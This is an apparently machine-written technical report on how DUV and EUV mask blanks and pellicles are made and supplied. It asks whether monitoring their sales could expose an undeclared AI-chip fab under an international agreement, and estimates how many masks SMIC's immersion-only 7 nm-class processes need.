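# Supply of DUV immersion mask blanks and pellicles for fabs without EUV

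## What mask blanks and pellicles are, and how their sale could reveal a hidden fab

A photomask is a glass plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a computer chip. Chip factories (fabs) build chips layer by layer on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each patterned layer, a machine called a scanner shines light through a photomask and projects a shrunken image of the pattern onto the wafer. Mask makers start from a mask blank, a glass plate that has been polished and coated but not yet patterned. They usually mount a pellicle, a thin transparent film on a frame, over the finished pattern to keep particles off it.

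The leading fabs print their finest layers with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, in scanners that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A fab that cannot get those scanners can instead use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography, which uses 193 nm light from an argon fluoride (ArF) laser and a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. One exposure at 193 nm is too coarse for the densest layers of an advanced chip, so the fab splits each of these layers across several exposures, most of which need their own photomask. Fabs without EUV therefore use many photomasks, and so need many blanks and pellicles.

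Supplies like these interest researchers who study how states could verify an agreement to limit AI chips, because a fab hidden from inspectors still has to buy supplies. If only a few companies sell something the fab needs, their sales records might show a customer that can't be matched to any declared fab. Whether sales of DUV blanks and pellicles could expose a hidden fab this way depends partly on the market for them and partly on the physical properties of the plate.

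### One plate, from quartz to scanner

Blank makers use synthetic quartz because natural quartz contains impurities, and 193 nm light requires very pure glass. Patsnap's *uhp quartz glass substrate*, a machine-written digest and so a weak source, describes the usual route, in which silicon tetrachloride reacts in a hydrogen-oxygen flame at about 1,900 °C and forms a fine silica soot that builds up on a support. A better source for the later steps is *光伏银浆龙头，拟收购 Blank Mask 资产* (Sun and Ao, 2026), a note from the Chinese broker Tianfeng Securities about a solar-paste company that wanted to buy a blank business. It lists cutting, grinding, polishing, cleaning, film coating, resist coating and testing.

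The standard plate is 6 inches square and a quarter of an inch thick, or about 152 by 152 by 6.4 mm. It must be extremely flat, because any bow throws the image out of focus or shifts it sideways. Takeuchi, Shibano and Kusama reported 6-inch plates flat to half a micrometre in 1999 (*Properties of our developing next-generation photomask substrate*), and requirements have tightened since.

The blank maker deposits one or more films, tens of nanometres thick, on the polished quartz, and then usually adds a resist, a coating whose solubility changes where an electron beam strikes it. Sun and Ao give the resist's thickness as 100 to 300 nm. A plate without resist still counts as a blank under the definition in *Mask Blank*, a glossary entry by Lasertec, a Japanese maker of inspection machines, which matters to anyone who wants to stockpile blanks. Some suppliers handle most of these steps themselves.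 Shin-Etsu Chemical of Japan puts its own films and resist on its own quartz, according to *Photomask Blanks* by its American arm, Shin-Etsu MicroSi.

Final testing is largely a search for defects. The scanner prints a flaw on the plate at a quarter of its size, but small flaws still matter because the pattern shrinks by the same factor. *Development and Characterization of a Thinner Binary Mask Absorber* (Faure, Badger and colleagues, 2010), a joint study by IBM, the mask maker Toppan and Shin-Etsu, describes masks for the 22 nm chip generation that needed clear and opaque features as small as 60 nm. A 60 nm pinhole in the blank would be as large as the smallest shapes in the pattern. At least one blank maker has reported polished quartz with 0.006 defects per square centimetre at a detection limit of 60 nm, or between one and two on a whole plate.

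The blank now goes to a mask shop. Photronics' *Form 10-K* (2025), the annual report of an American mask maker with eleven plants, describes how the shop converts the customer's circuit design into pattern data and writes the pattern into the resist with an electron beam or, for coarser work, a laser. Faure and colleagues used a 50 keV electron beam and resist 100 to 150 nm thick. A developer washes away the exposed resist (or, with a negative resist, the unexposed part), and two rounds of etching follow. First, a plasma of chlorine and oxygen cuts through a 5 nm layer of chromium wherever the resist has gone. A fluorine plasma then cuts the thicker molybdenum silicide film underneath, with the chromium as a stencil. The resist can be thin because it only has to survive the etching of the chromium, and thin resist holds finer lines. The finished line widths varied by less than 2 nm (three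 standard deviations) across a test plate.

*What is a Photomask?*, by the mask maker Compugraphics, lists the next steps as measuring line widths and pattern placement, inspecting the mask, repairing any defects and cleaning it a final time. The pellicle goes on after that. Photronics sometimes has to deliver the first few masks of a set within 24 hours of receiving the design, and much of its business ships one day to three weeks after the order. A mask shop can't meet these deadlines unless it already has blanks in stock.

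A pellicle protects a mask by keeping particles out of focus. Its frame holds a clear film a few millimetres from the pattern, so a particle that lands on the film is far outside the scanner's depth of focus and casts only a faint blur. The same particle on the pattern would print in every chip exposed with that mask until somebody noticed. The film must also transmit nearly all the light without bending it and survive millions of laser pulses, so a supplier cannot use just any clear plastic.

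The narrowest regular lines a scanner can print from a mask in one exposure are about a quarter of the light's wavelength divided by the lens's numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. Immersion scanners use 193 nm light and have a maximum aperture of 1.35, so the limit is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or roughly 36 nm for each line and each gap. In practice, chipmakers don't reach this limit. In an editorial printed alongside the paper by Faure and colleagues, Paul Ackmann of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries put the end of single exposure for logic chips at about the 40 nm generation and said he didn't expect lenses with a higher aperture.

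Fabs without EUV can use multipatterning to print lines closer together than a single immersion exposure allows. In the simplest form, the fab puts alternate lines of a dense layer on two masks and prints the second set in the gaps of the first. Another method prints coarse lines once, grows a thin film on both sides of each line, and then removes the line, leaving two finer lines in its place. Extra masks then trim away the unwanted pieces. Sun and Ao mention four exposures of a layer for 7 nm chips made with immersion scanners.

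### The blanks an immersion fab uses

Even an advanced chip has many coarse layers, which a fab prints on older, cheaper scanners, including some that use 248 nm light from a krypton fluoride (KrF) laser. One mask set therefore requires several kinds of blank.

The oldest kind is the chromium binary blank. "Binary" means that the finished mask either passes light or blocks it, in this case with a chromium film. Chromium served the industry for decades, but at immersion dimensions the film's thickness became a problem. Light scatters off the walls of a pattern that is nearly as tall as it is wide, which narrows the range of focus and exposure that produces a good image. Toppan's *omog masks* explains that the chromium film could not be made any thinner and still be opaque.

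OMOG, short for opaque molybdenum silicide on glass, was the replacement that Toppan developed with IBM and Shin-Etsu. The version in regular use when Faure and colleagues wrote had 60 nm of molybdenum silicide under the 5 nm of chromium. Its optical density was 3.0 at 193 nm, which means it let through one thousandth of the light. Their thinner version reached the same density with 47 nm because they raised the film's molybdenum and silicon content, which made it absorb nearly 30 percent more light per nanometre. Sun and Ao write that immersion ended the use of chromium as the light-blocking layer. That is true for critical layers, but chromium is still used as the etching stencil and on masks for coarse layers. Hoya, another Japanese blank maker, developed tantalum-based binary films for the same purpose as OMOG. Nikon Precision's *Advanced Binary Film for 193 nm Lithography Extension to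 Sub-32 nm Node* describes them as durable under cleaning and laser light.

Phase-shift blanks instead have a film that lets a little light through, typically 6 percent, and reverses its phase, so that its crests line up with the troughs of the light passing through the clear area beside it. Abachy's *Product-Proven Binary Masks*, a catalogue copy of Photronics' specifications, gives 6 percent and a half-wave shift for both KrF and ArF versions. Because intensity is proportional to the square of the wave's height, the wave leaving the film is about a quarter as high as the one in the clear area. From clear to dark, the wave's height therefore goes from 1 to about −0.25, and the light intensity falls to zero where the height crosses zero, which makes the printed edge sharper.

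The thickness of the film follows from the half-wave condition. Light has a shorter wavelength inside a film of refractive index n, so a film of thickness d holds nd/λ wavelengths, where λ is the wavelength in air. The same depth of air holds d/λ. Light that crosses the film therefore lags by (n − 1)d/λ wavelengths, and for a reversal of phase that lag must equal one half:

(n − 1)d / λ = 1/2, and so d = λ / (2(n − 1)).

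A molybdenum silicide film has n near 2.4 at 193 nm, so d = 193 / 2.8, or about 69 nm. The formula ignores reflections inside the film, which change the real figure somewhat. A one-nanometre error in thickness shifts the phase by 2.6 degrees. If the etching cuts into the quartz below, each nanometre of quartz lost adds about one degree. Because the phase shift fixes the thickness, the blank maker also has to tune the film's composition so that it passes 6 percent of the light. For the same reason, as Toppan notes, a phase-shift film could not be thinned as the binary film was.

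A fab chooses between binary and phase-shift blanks layer by layer, so an inspector could not infer from the type alone how advanced the buyer's chips are. *Photomasks for Semiconductors*, from Tekscend Photomask (formerly Toppan's mask business), assigns binary masks to lines wider than the exposure wavelength and phase-shift masks to narrower ones. The work on OMOG, a binary blank, does not fit that rule, because every critical line at the 22 nm generation is far narrower than 193 nm.

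### What a sale could show

Blank makers usually sell to mask shops, not to fabs. Captive mask shops belong to a chipmaker and supply its own fabs, while merchant mask shops are independent and sell to many customers. In a stock-exchange filing, Guanshi Technology, or 冠石科技 (2026), a Chinese company with a new mask plant, cited industry figures that put captive shops at about 65 percent of the world market and merchants at 35 percent. The captive share is higher for the most advanced chips because their masks contain process secrets that chipmakers prefer to keep in-house. A hidden fab with its own mask shop would appear as a customer in the blank makers' sales records. If it got its masks from a merchant, or from the captive shop of a declared sister fab, only the mask shop's records could reveal it. Pellicles follow a similar path, since the mask shop normally mounts them.

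The argument for watching such sales records comes from nuclear arms control. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) considers three ways a country could make AI chips in secret: under-reporting output at a declared fab, hiding machines inside a declared fab, or running an undeclared fab. To find an undeclared fab, Baker proposes using satellites and other remote surveillance to spot construction, monitoring fab suppliers' sales for undeclared purchases of machines or materials, and inspecting suspected sites at short notice. Baker does not single out blanks and pellicles, which are two of the many fab materials whose sales could be monitored.

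Intelligence agencies already watch nuclear-related trade in this way. Baker gives the example of Syria, whose atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral, between 2002 and 2006. Syria later told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that the barite was for shielding radiation-therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers listed its purpose as acid filtration. After the destruction of a building that the IAEA suspected had housed a reactor, the Syrian buyers stopped further deliveries. None of this proved that there had been a reactor, but it made Syria's explanation hard to believe. Baker considers such evidence often suggestive but seldom decisive, so inspectors need a right of access to follow it up.

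*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that building a chip supply chain covertly would be very difficult, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) rules out covert production of frontier AI chips today because the fabs are too large and complex. These conclusions rest partly on bottlenecks such as ASML's monopoly on EUV machines. A fab that relies on multipatterning avoids that bottleneck, so it matters whether its mask blanks and pellicles could provide another.

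Even in the best case, a hidden fab that made only one or two chip designs would add little to the blank makers' recorded sales, because it would need few masks relative to its output. Photronics tells its investors that demand for masks depends mainly on how many new designs customers release and much less on how many chips they sell. A fab that prints millions of copies of a single AI processor needs one mask set, plus spares and replacements, while a foundry with hundreds of small customers needs hundreds of sets for the same number of wafers.

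### Five conditions for detection

Sales of a good can reveal an undeclared fab only if the good has few suppliers, inspectors can reach those suppliers, there is little lawful demand to hide a purchase in, buyers cannot easily store or reuse the good, and no ready substitute exists.

If there are few suppliers, inspectors can collect records from all of them. They need complete coverage because an evader needs only one seller whose records go unchecked. Photronics buys its blanks primarily from Japanese and South Korean firms and warns investors that the number of suppliers is limited. That is promising, although a number that seems limited to a buyer may still be more than inspectors want to cover. The count should include only firms that can make the particular grade. A maker of chromium blanks for coarse layers does not count as a source of ArF phase-shift blanks until its phase-shift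 blanks have passed qualification, a customer's months of testing.

Access to a supplier's sales records depends on law and politics. A government that has joined the agreement can order companies on its own soil to open their books, but not companies abroad. The worst case is a supplier in the same country as the hidden fab, because the state hiding the fab then controls both the buyer and the seller. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, calls the chip supply chain easy to monitor but makes an exception for China's emerging domestic chain. A single qualified supplier in China would weaken monitoring more than several additional ones in Japan.

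The condition on lawful demand is probably the hardest for DUV goods to meet. The same ArF blank can become a mask for a phone chip, a memory chip or an AI processor, and an inspector can't tell which from the unpatterned plate. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) raises this difficulty for financial intelligence in general, since many AI-related purchases have legitimate alternative uses. Photronics alone sold masks to about 636 customers in its 2025 financial year, so an inspector who sees blanks shipped to such a company can't tell from the shipment whose chips they will help make.

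The remedy would be a material balance, which compares what a site received with what it used, scrapped and still holds. A shop could cheat by overstating its scrap. If it received 5,000 blanks in a year and spoiled 10 percent but reported 12 percent, it could divert 100 blanks without leaving a gap in its records. An inspector could catch this only by counting the broken and rejected blanks. This is feasible, since nuclear inspectors already count and weigh material, and quartz plates are easier to count than uranium powder. But it would require regular inspections of every mask shop that handles the relevant blanks, which is more work than checking a few suppliers' books.

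A state could stockpile blanks by buying them before the agreement takes effect, or by buying a few extra each year through a declared fab. Resist loses its sensitivity with age, so a coated blank has a limited shelf life. The quartz and its metal films last much longer, so a mask shop with its own coating equipment could store plates without resist and coat them as needed. A plant that can polish quartz and deposit films can also strip rejected masks and reuse the quartz, though this is harder. The stockpile need not be large, because one mask set can pattern many wafers.

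A fab that cannot get phase-shift blanks might use a different blank or do without masks. Photronics' *Advanced Binary OPC Masks* describes masks that shift phase with trenches cut into the silica instead of a phase-shift film. By the formula above, with n about 1.56 for quartz at 193 nm, the trenches would be about 172 nm deep. A mask shop could in principle make such masks from ordinary chromium blanks, though the process is more difficult and restricts the chip's layout. Ackmann's editorial listed direct writing on the wafer and nanoimprint, which presses the pattern into the resist with a mould, among the possible successors to optical lithography. Direct writing needs no mask, but a beam that draws every chip line by line is far too slow for volume production. A fab could also leave off the pellicle and accept the risk that one particle spoils every wafer until the next inspection. That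 would make little sense for a commercial foundry, but a state that wants a modest number of chips and does not mind the cost might tolerate it.

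## EUV mask blanks: the case for comparison

EUV mask blanks come much closer to meeting these conditions, because they are very hard to make and have only one use. Almost everything absorbs light at 13.5 nm, including quartz and air, so an EUV scanner works in a vacuum and its masks reflect the light instead of letting it through. An EUV blank is a mirror covered with an unpatterned, light-absorbing film.

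### How an EUV blank is built

The base of an EUV mask blank is a plate of special glass that hardly expands when the light warms it. The specification allows about five parts per billion per degree, or less than a nanometre across a 6-inch plate. Ordinary quartz would expand by about 75 nm per degree, or nearly 20 nm on the wafer, while chipmakers align their finest layers to within a few nanometres.

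The blank maker coats this glass with 40 to 50 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers. Each boundary between the two materials reflects only a little EUV light, but the whole stack reflects about two thirds of it if the reflections arrive in step. They do so when the trip down through one pair and back up is one wavelength long. For a pair of thickness d,

2d = λ, and so d = 13.5 / 2 = 6.75 nm.

Real layer pairs are about 6.9 nm thick, based on figures in *EUV mask technologies* (2024), a conference paper on the mask industry. The reason is that the light arrives at a slight angle and bends inside the layers. The maker has to repeat this thickness dozens of times. A one percent error is 0.07 nm, less than the width of an atom, yet it shifts the wavelength the mirror reflects best by one percent, away from the one the scanner's mirrors are tuned to.

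A thin ruthenium cap protects the mirror. The absorber above it is typically a tantalum compound about 65 nm thick, as *Identifying new absorber materials for EUV photomasks* (Stern, Grimbergen and colleagues, 2023) describes. The mask shop etches the pattern into the absorber, exposing the mirror underneath. A conductive film on the back lets the scanner hold the plate electrostatically.

Defects are the main difficulty with EUV mask blanks. A bump under the mirror shortens the light's path by twice the bump's height, because the light travels in and back out. At the EUV wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, a one-nanometre bump therefore shifts the phase by 2/13.5 of a full turn, or 53 degrees. On a DUV mask, a nanometre of quartz shifts it by about one degree, so a flaw too small to matter there can spoil an EUV mask. The mask shop can't repair a flaw buried under 40 pairs of layers, though it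 can sometimes place the pattern so that the absorber covers it. Longer-wavelength light doesn't reliably show how such a flaw will print, so Lasertec developed inspection machines that use EUV light.

### Who can make one

Many companies tried to make EUV blanks of sufficient quality, but *EUV mask technologies* identifies only two that reached mass supply, Hoya and the Japanese glassmaker AGC. The industry has long known how to polish and coat glass, but few firms have managed to deposit so many precise layers with almost no particles and then find the remaining defects.

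The coating step uses ion beam deposition, in which a beam of ions knocks atoms off a block of molybdenum or silicon and the atoms settle on the glass. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told the Korean trade outlet TheElec that no company could make EUV blanks without the ion beam machines of Veeco, an American firm. If that still holds, inspectors could also look for new blank makers by monitoring Veeco's sales.

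South Korea's S&S Tech, which already sells DUV blanks, is the closest to becoming a third supplier. It started developing EUV blanks in 2020, settled on the film structure by 2022 and spent the next two years controlling defects, according to its *Investors Relations* (2026). It also invested about 100 billion won in an EUV centre in Yongin, which opened in October 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *S&S Tech Completes "Yongin EUV-dedicated Center"* (2025).

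Samsung wants a Korean source of EUV blanks and owns shares in S&S Tech, but its approval of the company's blanks has been repeatedly delayed. In July 2025, *Samsung, S&S Tech advance EUV mask localization* (Chen) gave the second half of that year as the target for final certification. By January 2026, the plan was to start using the blanks as early as the second quarter (Tsai and Kuo, *Samsung will adopt South Korea-made mask blanks to EUV process*). In April, *Samsung tests domestic EUV masks to cut Japan reliance at 4nm* (DIGITIMES) reported that Samsung had begun testing them on its 4 nm foundry line. In November, the blanks were still in final evaluation. Their main film properties met Samsung's requirements, but particle counts and some other measures did not, according to *空白掩膜版供需矛盾凸显* (Zheng, 2026), a Chinese digest of Korean press reports. *근거 있는 자신감* (Lee and Kim, 2025), a Korean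 broker's note, forecast 15 to 20 billion won in EUV blank sales for 2026, which now looks optimistic.

Zheng puts Hoya's share of the world market at 70 to 75 percent and AGC's at 20 to 25 percent. Lee and Kim also give Hoya more than 70 percent. The abstract of a market-research report, *Global EUV Mask Blanks Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032*, also lists only these two as commercial suppliers but ranks AGC first, with over 59 percent. That ranking is probably wrong, since Hoya's *Review of Operations* claims an "exceptionally high market share" and Samsung, one of the largest buyers, now gets more than 90 percent of its EUV blanks from Hoya. Samsung used to split its orders about 80 to 20 between Hoya and AGC, until AGC had quality problems and specifications changed.

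### The five conditions applied to EUV

EUV mask blanks have two commercial suppliers, and perhaps soon a third, so inspectors could realistically collect every sales record. They would need the cooperation of Japan, of South Korea once S&S Tech starts selling, and of Singapore, where Hoya has a plant and is building another for about 42 billion yen. None of these countries is an obvious candidate to hide an AI chip fab, so a hidden fab and its blank supplier would probably be under different governments.

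Lawful demand is large but easy to trace. *EUV mask technologies* counts eight captive and merchant mask shops that make EUV masks. The blanks have no use without an EUV scanner, because a DUV scanner has to shine its light through the mask. Each order should therefore be traceable to a declared EUV scanner owned by the buyer or one of its customers. A buyer who can't name one would struggle to justify the order. Research institutes and makers of inspection tools are exceptions, but they need few blanks and inspectors could list them in advance. This traceability is the strongest argument for monitoring EUV blanks, and there is no comparable argument for ArF blanks.

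EUV blanks may become even easier to recognise. *中은 EUV도 막혔는데…삼성·TSMC·인텔, ASML과 '초격차'* (박 and 황, 2026) reports that ASML and its largest customers want to replace the 6-inch mask with a larger one, with a pilot line in 2031 and use in production from 2033. But the difference in size might not last. In 2023, Frank Abboud of Intel described an industry workshop on a 6-by-12-inch format where TSMC proposed using large masks for DUV as well.

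A hidden fab that gets its masks from a declared mask shop would be much harder to catch. Zheng reports that Samsung uses about 5,500 EUV blanks a year and that one 4 nm chip needs 15 or 16 EUV masks. Suppose a hidden 4 nm fab introduces one design a year and keeps two copies of each of 16 masks, and the mask shop ruins one blank for every good mask it makes. The fab's masks would use 64 blanks a year, just over one percent of Samsung's consumption. A mask shop could hide that many in its scrap figures.

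Growth in lawful demand will make such a diversion harder to see. Samsung expects to need about 25 percent more blanks each year for the next three years, which would raise its annual demand to roughly 10,700. Its newer processes use more EUV layers. A 3 nm chip needs about 20 masks, and a 2 nm chip needs 25 to 27. Samsung's current generation of memory chips needs six or seven, and the next will need about ten.

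The same small numbers make stockpiling feasible. Ten years' supply for the hypothetical fab is 640 blanks, and a buyer of Samsung's size could accumulate them by ordering four percent more than it needs for three years. Stored blanks can pick up particles, and their surfaces slowly oxidise, so the owner would have to keep them in clean sealed boxes and inspect them again before use. The current shortage would also make stockpiling harder. Samsung has asked Hoya for more blanks than it can supply, and the new Singapore plant doesn't open until the 2028 financial year.

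No other blank works in an EUV scanner, but a fab can fall back on multipatterning with ArF blanks, at considerable cost. *EUV mask technologies* cites an estimate that a single EUV exposure cuts the steps and costs of a quadruple-patterned layer to nearly a third. A state hiding a fab might well pay the difference, in which case even perfect records of EUV blank sales would not reveal the fab.

### Why not just watch the scanners?

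EUV scanners have one supplier, ASML, and one supplier is easier to monitor than two. 박 and 황 recount that the Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping the scanners to China since 2019. The machines are enormous, cost well over a hundred million dollars each and depend on ASML's engineers for maintenance, so ASML should know where each one is. A missing scanner would be better evidence than an unusual order for mask blanks.

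The argument for tracking blanks as well as scanners is that a fab may run a scanner for decades after buying it, and it needs new masks throughout that time. If inspectors miss the sale of a scanner, or if the sale took place before the agreement, they may not get another chance to detect it. Samsung's 5,500 blanks would make about 350 complete sets of 4 nm masks. That is far more than the number of new designs it is likely to launch in a year, so many of the blanks presumably go into revisions, spares and replacements. Regular orders could also reveal that a scanner declared idle is in use.

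This argument is sound, but it adds little as long as ASML can account for all its machines. Blank sales matter more if somebody gets a working scanner without buying it from ASML.

### China's own scanner

Chinese engineers have assembled a prototype EUV scanner with parts from older ASML machines, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025), which relays a Reuters investigation. TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*, drawing on the same investigation, adds that the project bought some components on second-hand markets through middlemen. A scanner built this way would not appear in ASML's sales records as a scanner.

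The prototype, in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, produces EUV light but had not exposed a wafer as of August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (Tom's Hardware). The Chinese government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. One Chinese research group has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with roughly 600 in ASML's production machines. In October, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented a 15-watt source whose parts are claimed to be 90 percent Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts that source three to five years from mass production.

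Korean specialists are more sceptical. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV scanner within ten years. Ahn, the Hanyang professor, suspects the announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies to lift export controls. But these doubts concern commercial machines, and a hidden fab could manage with a much less capable one.

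Exposure speed falls roughly in line with power, so a scanner that handles 200 wafers an hour at 600 watts would handle about five an hour at 15 watts. If it ran half the time and each wafer needed 16 EUV exposures, it would finish about 1,400 wafers a year. With about 60 large processors per wafer, this rough calculation gives 80,000 processors a year before rejects. Langdao Silex has only a light source, and a scanner's mirrors and moving stages are also hard to build. Even so, commercial viability is the wrong threshold for an arms-control inspector.

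China would also need EUV blanks, which no Chinese company yet sells. The mirrors inside a scanner have the same kind of molybdenum-silicon coating as a blank, so a country that can build the scanner has much of the know-how to coat a blank. But it may not be able to make the coating clean enough. A tiny flaw on a mirror only dims or scatters the light a little, because the scanner does not focus the mirror's surface onto the wafer, while a flaw on the mask can print in every chip. S&S Tech's particle problem, six years into development, suggests China could have a working scanner well before it has good blanks.

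During that gap, foreign blank sales would be a valuable clue, and Hoya and AGC would have reason to question an unfamiliar customer. A middleman might still get a few dozen blanks from a declared buyer. China could also start with domestic blanks that Samsung would reject, hide some of the defects under the absorber, and scrap more chips. Once China makes both the scanner and the blanks, inspectors will have no foreign sales of either to find.

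## SMIC's processes: how many masks a fab without EUV needs

China has to make its densest chips on immersion machines until it has a working EUV scanner and good EUV blanks. SMIC, China's largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), has shipped such chips since about 2022. It doesn't publish its mask counts, but engineers can cut open a finished chip, measure the spacing of its lines and estimate how many exposures each layer needed.

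### What the teardowns found

SMIC's 7 nm-class processes are called N+1, N+2 and N+3. Huawei used N+2 for several phone processors from 2023 onwards. Measurements in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), by the chip analysis firm TechInsights, established that Huawei's newer Kirin 9030 uses N+3. The firm found N+3 denser than N+2 but well behind the commercial 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) use a teardown by the research firm SemiAnalysis to calculate a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3, against 107.7 million for TSMC's N6. TSMC has made N6 chips in volume since 2020 and prints a few of their layers with EUV. SMIC has so matched the density of an early EUV process with immersion alone, though Ahmad and Wagner stress that this makes its process more complex and harder to control.

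Both teardowns examined phone processors, not AI chips. HiSilicon, the Huawei subsidiary that designs the Kirin, also designs Huawei's Ascend AI accelerators, and Ahmad and Wagner raise the possibility that SMIC will apply its experience with N+3 to making those. The type of chip matters little for counting masks, because the process largely fixes the lowest and most demanding layers, and only the upper wiring layers vary much between designs. A bigger chip doesn't need more masks either, though fewer copies of it fit on each one. The Kirin 9030 covers about 140 square millimetres, so one mask has room for several copies, while a large AI processor might fill the mask by itself.

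### The limit of a single exposure

Engineers describe how tightly a chip packs its lines by the pitch, the distance from one line to the same point on the next. Half the pitch is the width of one line if lines and gaps are equal. For a single exposure,

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / NA,

where NA is the lens's numerical aperture and k1 measures how hard the fab pushes its optics. For regular lines, k1 can't go below 0.25, which gives the 36 nm limit mentioned earlier. Fabs in production manage about 0.28:

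0.28 × 193 / 1.35 = 40 nm, or a pitch of 80 nm.

Bill Arnold of ASML also puts the limit for immersion at a half-pitch of about 40 nm.

Chipmakers number the metal wiring layers upwards from the transistors, starting with M0. Ahmad and Wagner measured pitches of 80 to 82 nm on SMIC's M4 to M6, which is close to this limit but still wide enough to print each layer with one mask. The layers below M4 all need multipatterning. M0 to M3 have pitches of 32.5, 38, 40 and 44 nm. The gates that switch the transistors repeat every 57 nm, and the fins, the thin silicon ridges that carry the current, repeat every 32 nm.

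### Three ways to go below it

The most direct method is to split a layer's lines between masks and repeat the exposure and etching for each mask. Two rounds at an 80 nm pitch give a 40 nm pitch, and three could in principle reach 27 nm. Each round adds one mask, whose pattern has to line up with the previous one. If the second exposure lands 3 nm too far to the left, the 20 nm gaps on either side of each line it prints become 17 nm on the left and 23 nm on the right.

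Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids that error by letting a film set the spacing. To make lines at a 40 nm pitch, the fab

1. prints temporary "core" lines at an 80 nm pitch and trims them to a width of 20 nm;
2. coats them with an even film 20 nm thick;
3. etches straight down, which removes the film from flat surfaces but leaves it standing on the sides of each core line;
4. dissolves the core lines, leaving two thin walls where each one stood; and
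5. etches the pattern of the walls into the layer below.

In self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP), the fab uses these walls as new core lines and coats them again, which halves the pitch once more. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC prints the cores for its fins at a 128 nm pitch, which becomes 64 nm after one film and 32 nm after two.

M0 has a 32.5 nm pitch and needs quadruple patterning. Double patterning would require core lines at a 65 nm pitch, which gives a k1 of 32.5 × 1.35 / 193 = 0.23, below the physical limit. With quadruple patterning, the core pitch is 130 nm and k1 is a comfortable 0.45. M1, at a 38 nm pitch, is just within reach of double patterning, with a k1 of 0.27.

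Each self-aligned method needs only one mask for the lines. The extra masks are for cuts, because the films can only produce long unbroken lines that join in loops around the ends of the cores, while a circuit needs thousands of short separate wires. The fab therefore uses cut masks to remove parts of the lines, or block masks to stop parts from forming. A cut mask has the same resolution limit as any other, so if two cuts are too close together, the fab has to put them on different masks. A small rectangular cut also tends to print as an ellipse, which can leave sharp corners on the wire or nick its neighbour.

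Estimates for a quadruple-patterned layer range from three to five masks. According to *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, by the lithography blogger chentfred, the method in a patent application that SMIC filed in October 2024 uses one core mask and up to four cut or block masks for a 24 nm pitch. A method from the Chinese toolmaker SiCarrier needs three masks for a 28 nm pitch if designers keep the breaks in the wires well apart, according to chentfred's *SiCarrier's SAQP-Class Patterning Technique*. It makes neighbouring lines out of different materials, so that a chemical that cuts one line leaves the next intact, and the cuts can be larger. For a 32 nm pitch, almost the same as SMIC's M0, Printed Electronics Now's *imec presents patterning solutions for n5 equivalent metal layers* (2017) gives the immersion option as quadruple patterning with three block masks, or four masks in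 all. The Belgian research institute imec considered that too expensive and proposed EUV instead.

### Counting the multipatterned layers

An anonymous poster on the forum of SemiWiki, a chip industry website, estimates from photographs of the chip how many masks each of SMIC's lower metal layers needs. The poster assumes three or four cut masks for layers where the breaks in the wires are small and crowded, such as M0 and M1. M2 and M3 have fewer such breaks, so the poster assumes two masks for the lines and one for the cuts. A forum post is a weak source, but its figure for M0 matches imec's.

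*The Impact of EUV on the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Jones, 2018) is the best source for the contacts and vias, the vertical connections between layers. Jones, who runs a firm that models chipmaking costs, assumed three rounds of exposure and etching for each of five levels in a 7 nm process without EUV. Holes need more masks than lines at the same pitch because they blur in both directions. For the fins, an imec table on SemiWiki lists quadruple patterning with two cut masks at the 7 nm generation. The single cut for the gates in the table below is an assumption.

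| Layer | Pitch | Method | Masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | 32 nm | SAQP and two cuts | 3 |
| Gates | 57 nm | SADP and one cut | 2 |
| Contacts and lowest vias (five levels) | about 60 nm | three exposures each | 15 |
| M0 | 32.5 nm | SAQP and three or four cuts | 4–5 |
| M1 | 38 nm | SADP and three cuts | 4 |
| M2 | 40 nm | two line masks and one cut | 3 |
| M3 | 44 nm | two line masks and one cut | 3 |
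| Total | | | 34–35 |

The sources disagree about some of the patterning methods. The forum analysis reports quadruple patterning on M1, while Ahmad and Wagner report double patterning. This doesn't affect the mask count, since either method uses a single core mask.

ASML's own figures give a similar total. The forum thread *Latest update on EUV, immersion and ASML's roadmap for 2020-2025* includes a member's summary of the slides from the company's 2016 investor day. ASML counted 54 immersion exposures for a 7 nm chip without EUV, and 19 immersion plus nine EUV exposures with it. Nine EUV exposures would thus replace 35 immersion exposures. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives "up to 34 patterning steps" for 7 nm with DUV, which probably refers to the same group of layers.

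ASML sells EUV scanners, so it has a reason to make the alternative look bad. A critic in the same thread argued that ASML's count assumed the worst case, and that two cut masks would probably be enough where ASML seemed to assume four. Jones also counts fewer masks, with nine EUV layers replacing 23 immersion masks, while the table has 29 or 30 for what are probably the same nine levels. On his count, the total would be about 28.

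### The complete mask set

Jones puts the complete set for a 7 nm process without EUV at 83 masks. If the fab uses EUV for the contacts and vias, five EUV masks replace 15 immersion masks and the set falls to 73. This 12 percent reduction is close to the roughly 10 percent that CDRinfo reported for TSMC's first EUV process. Semiconductor Engineering's *Survey* reports an average among surveyed mask makers of 76 masks per set for processes from 7 nm up to 11 nm, compared with 25 at 130 nm and above.

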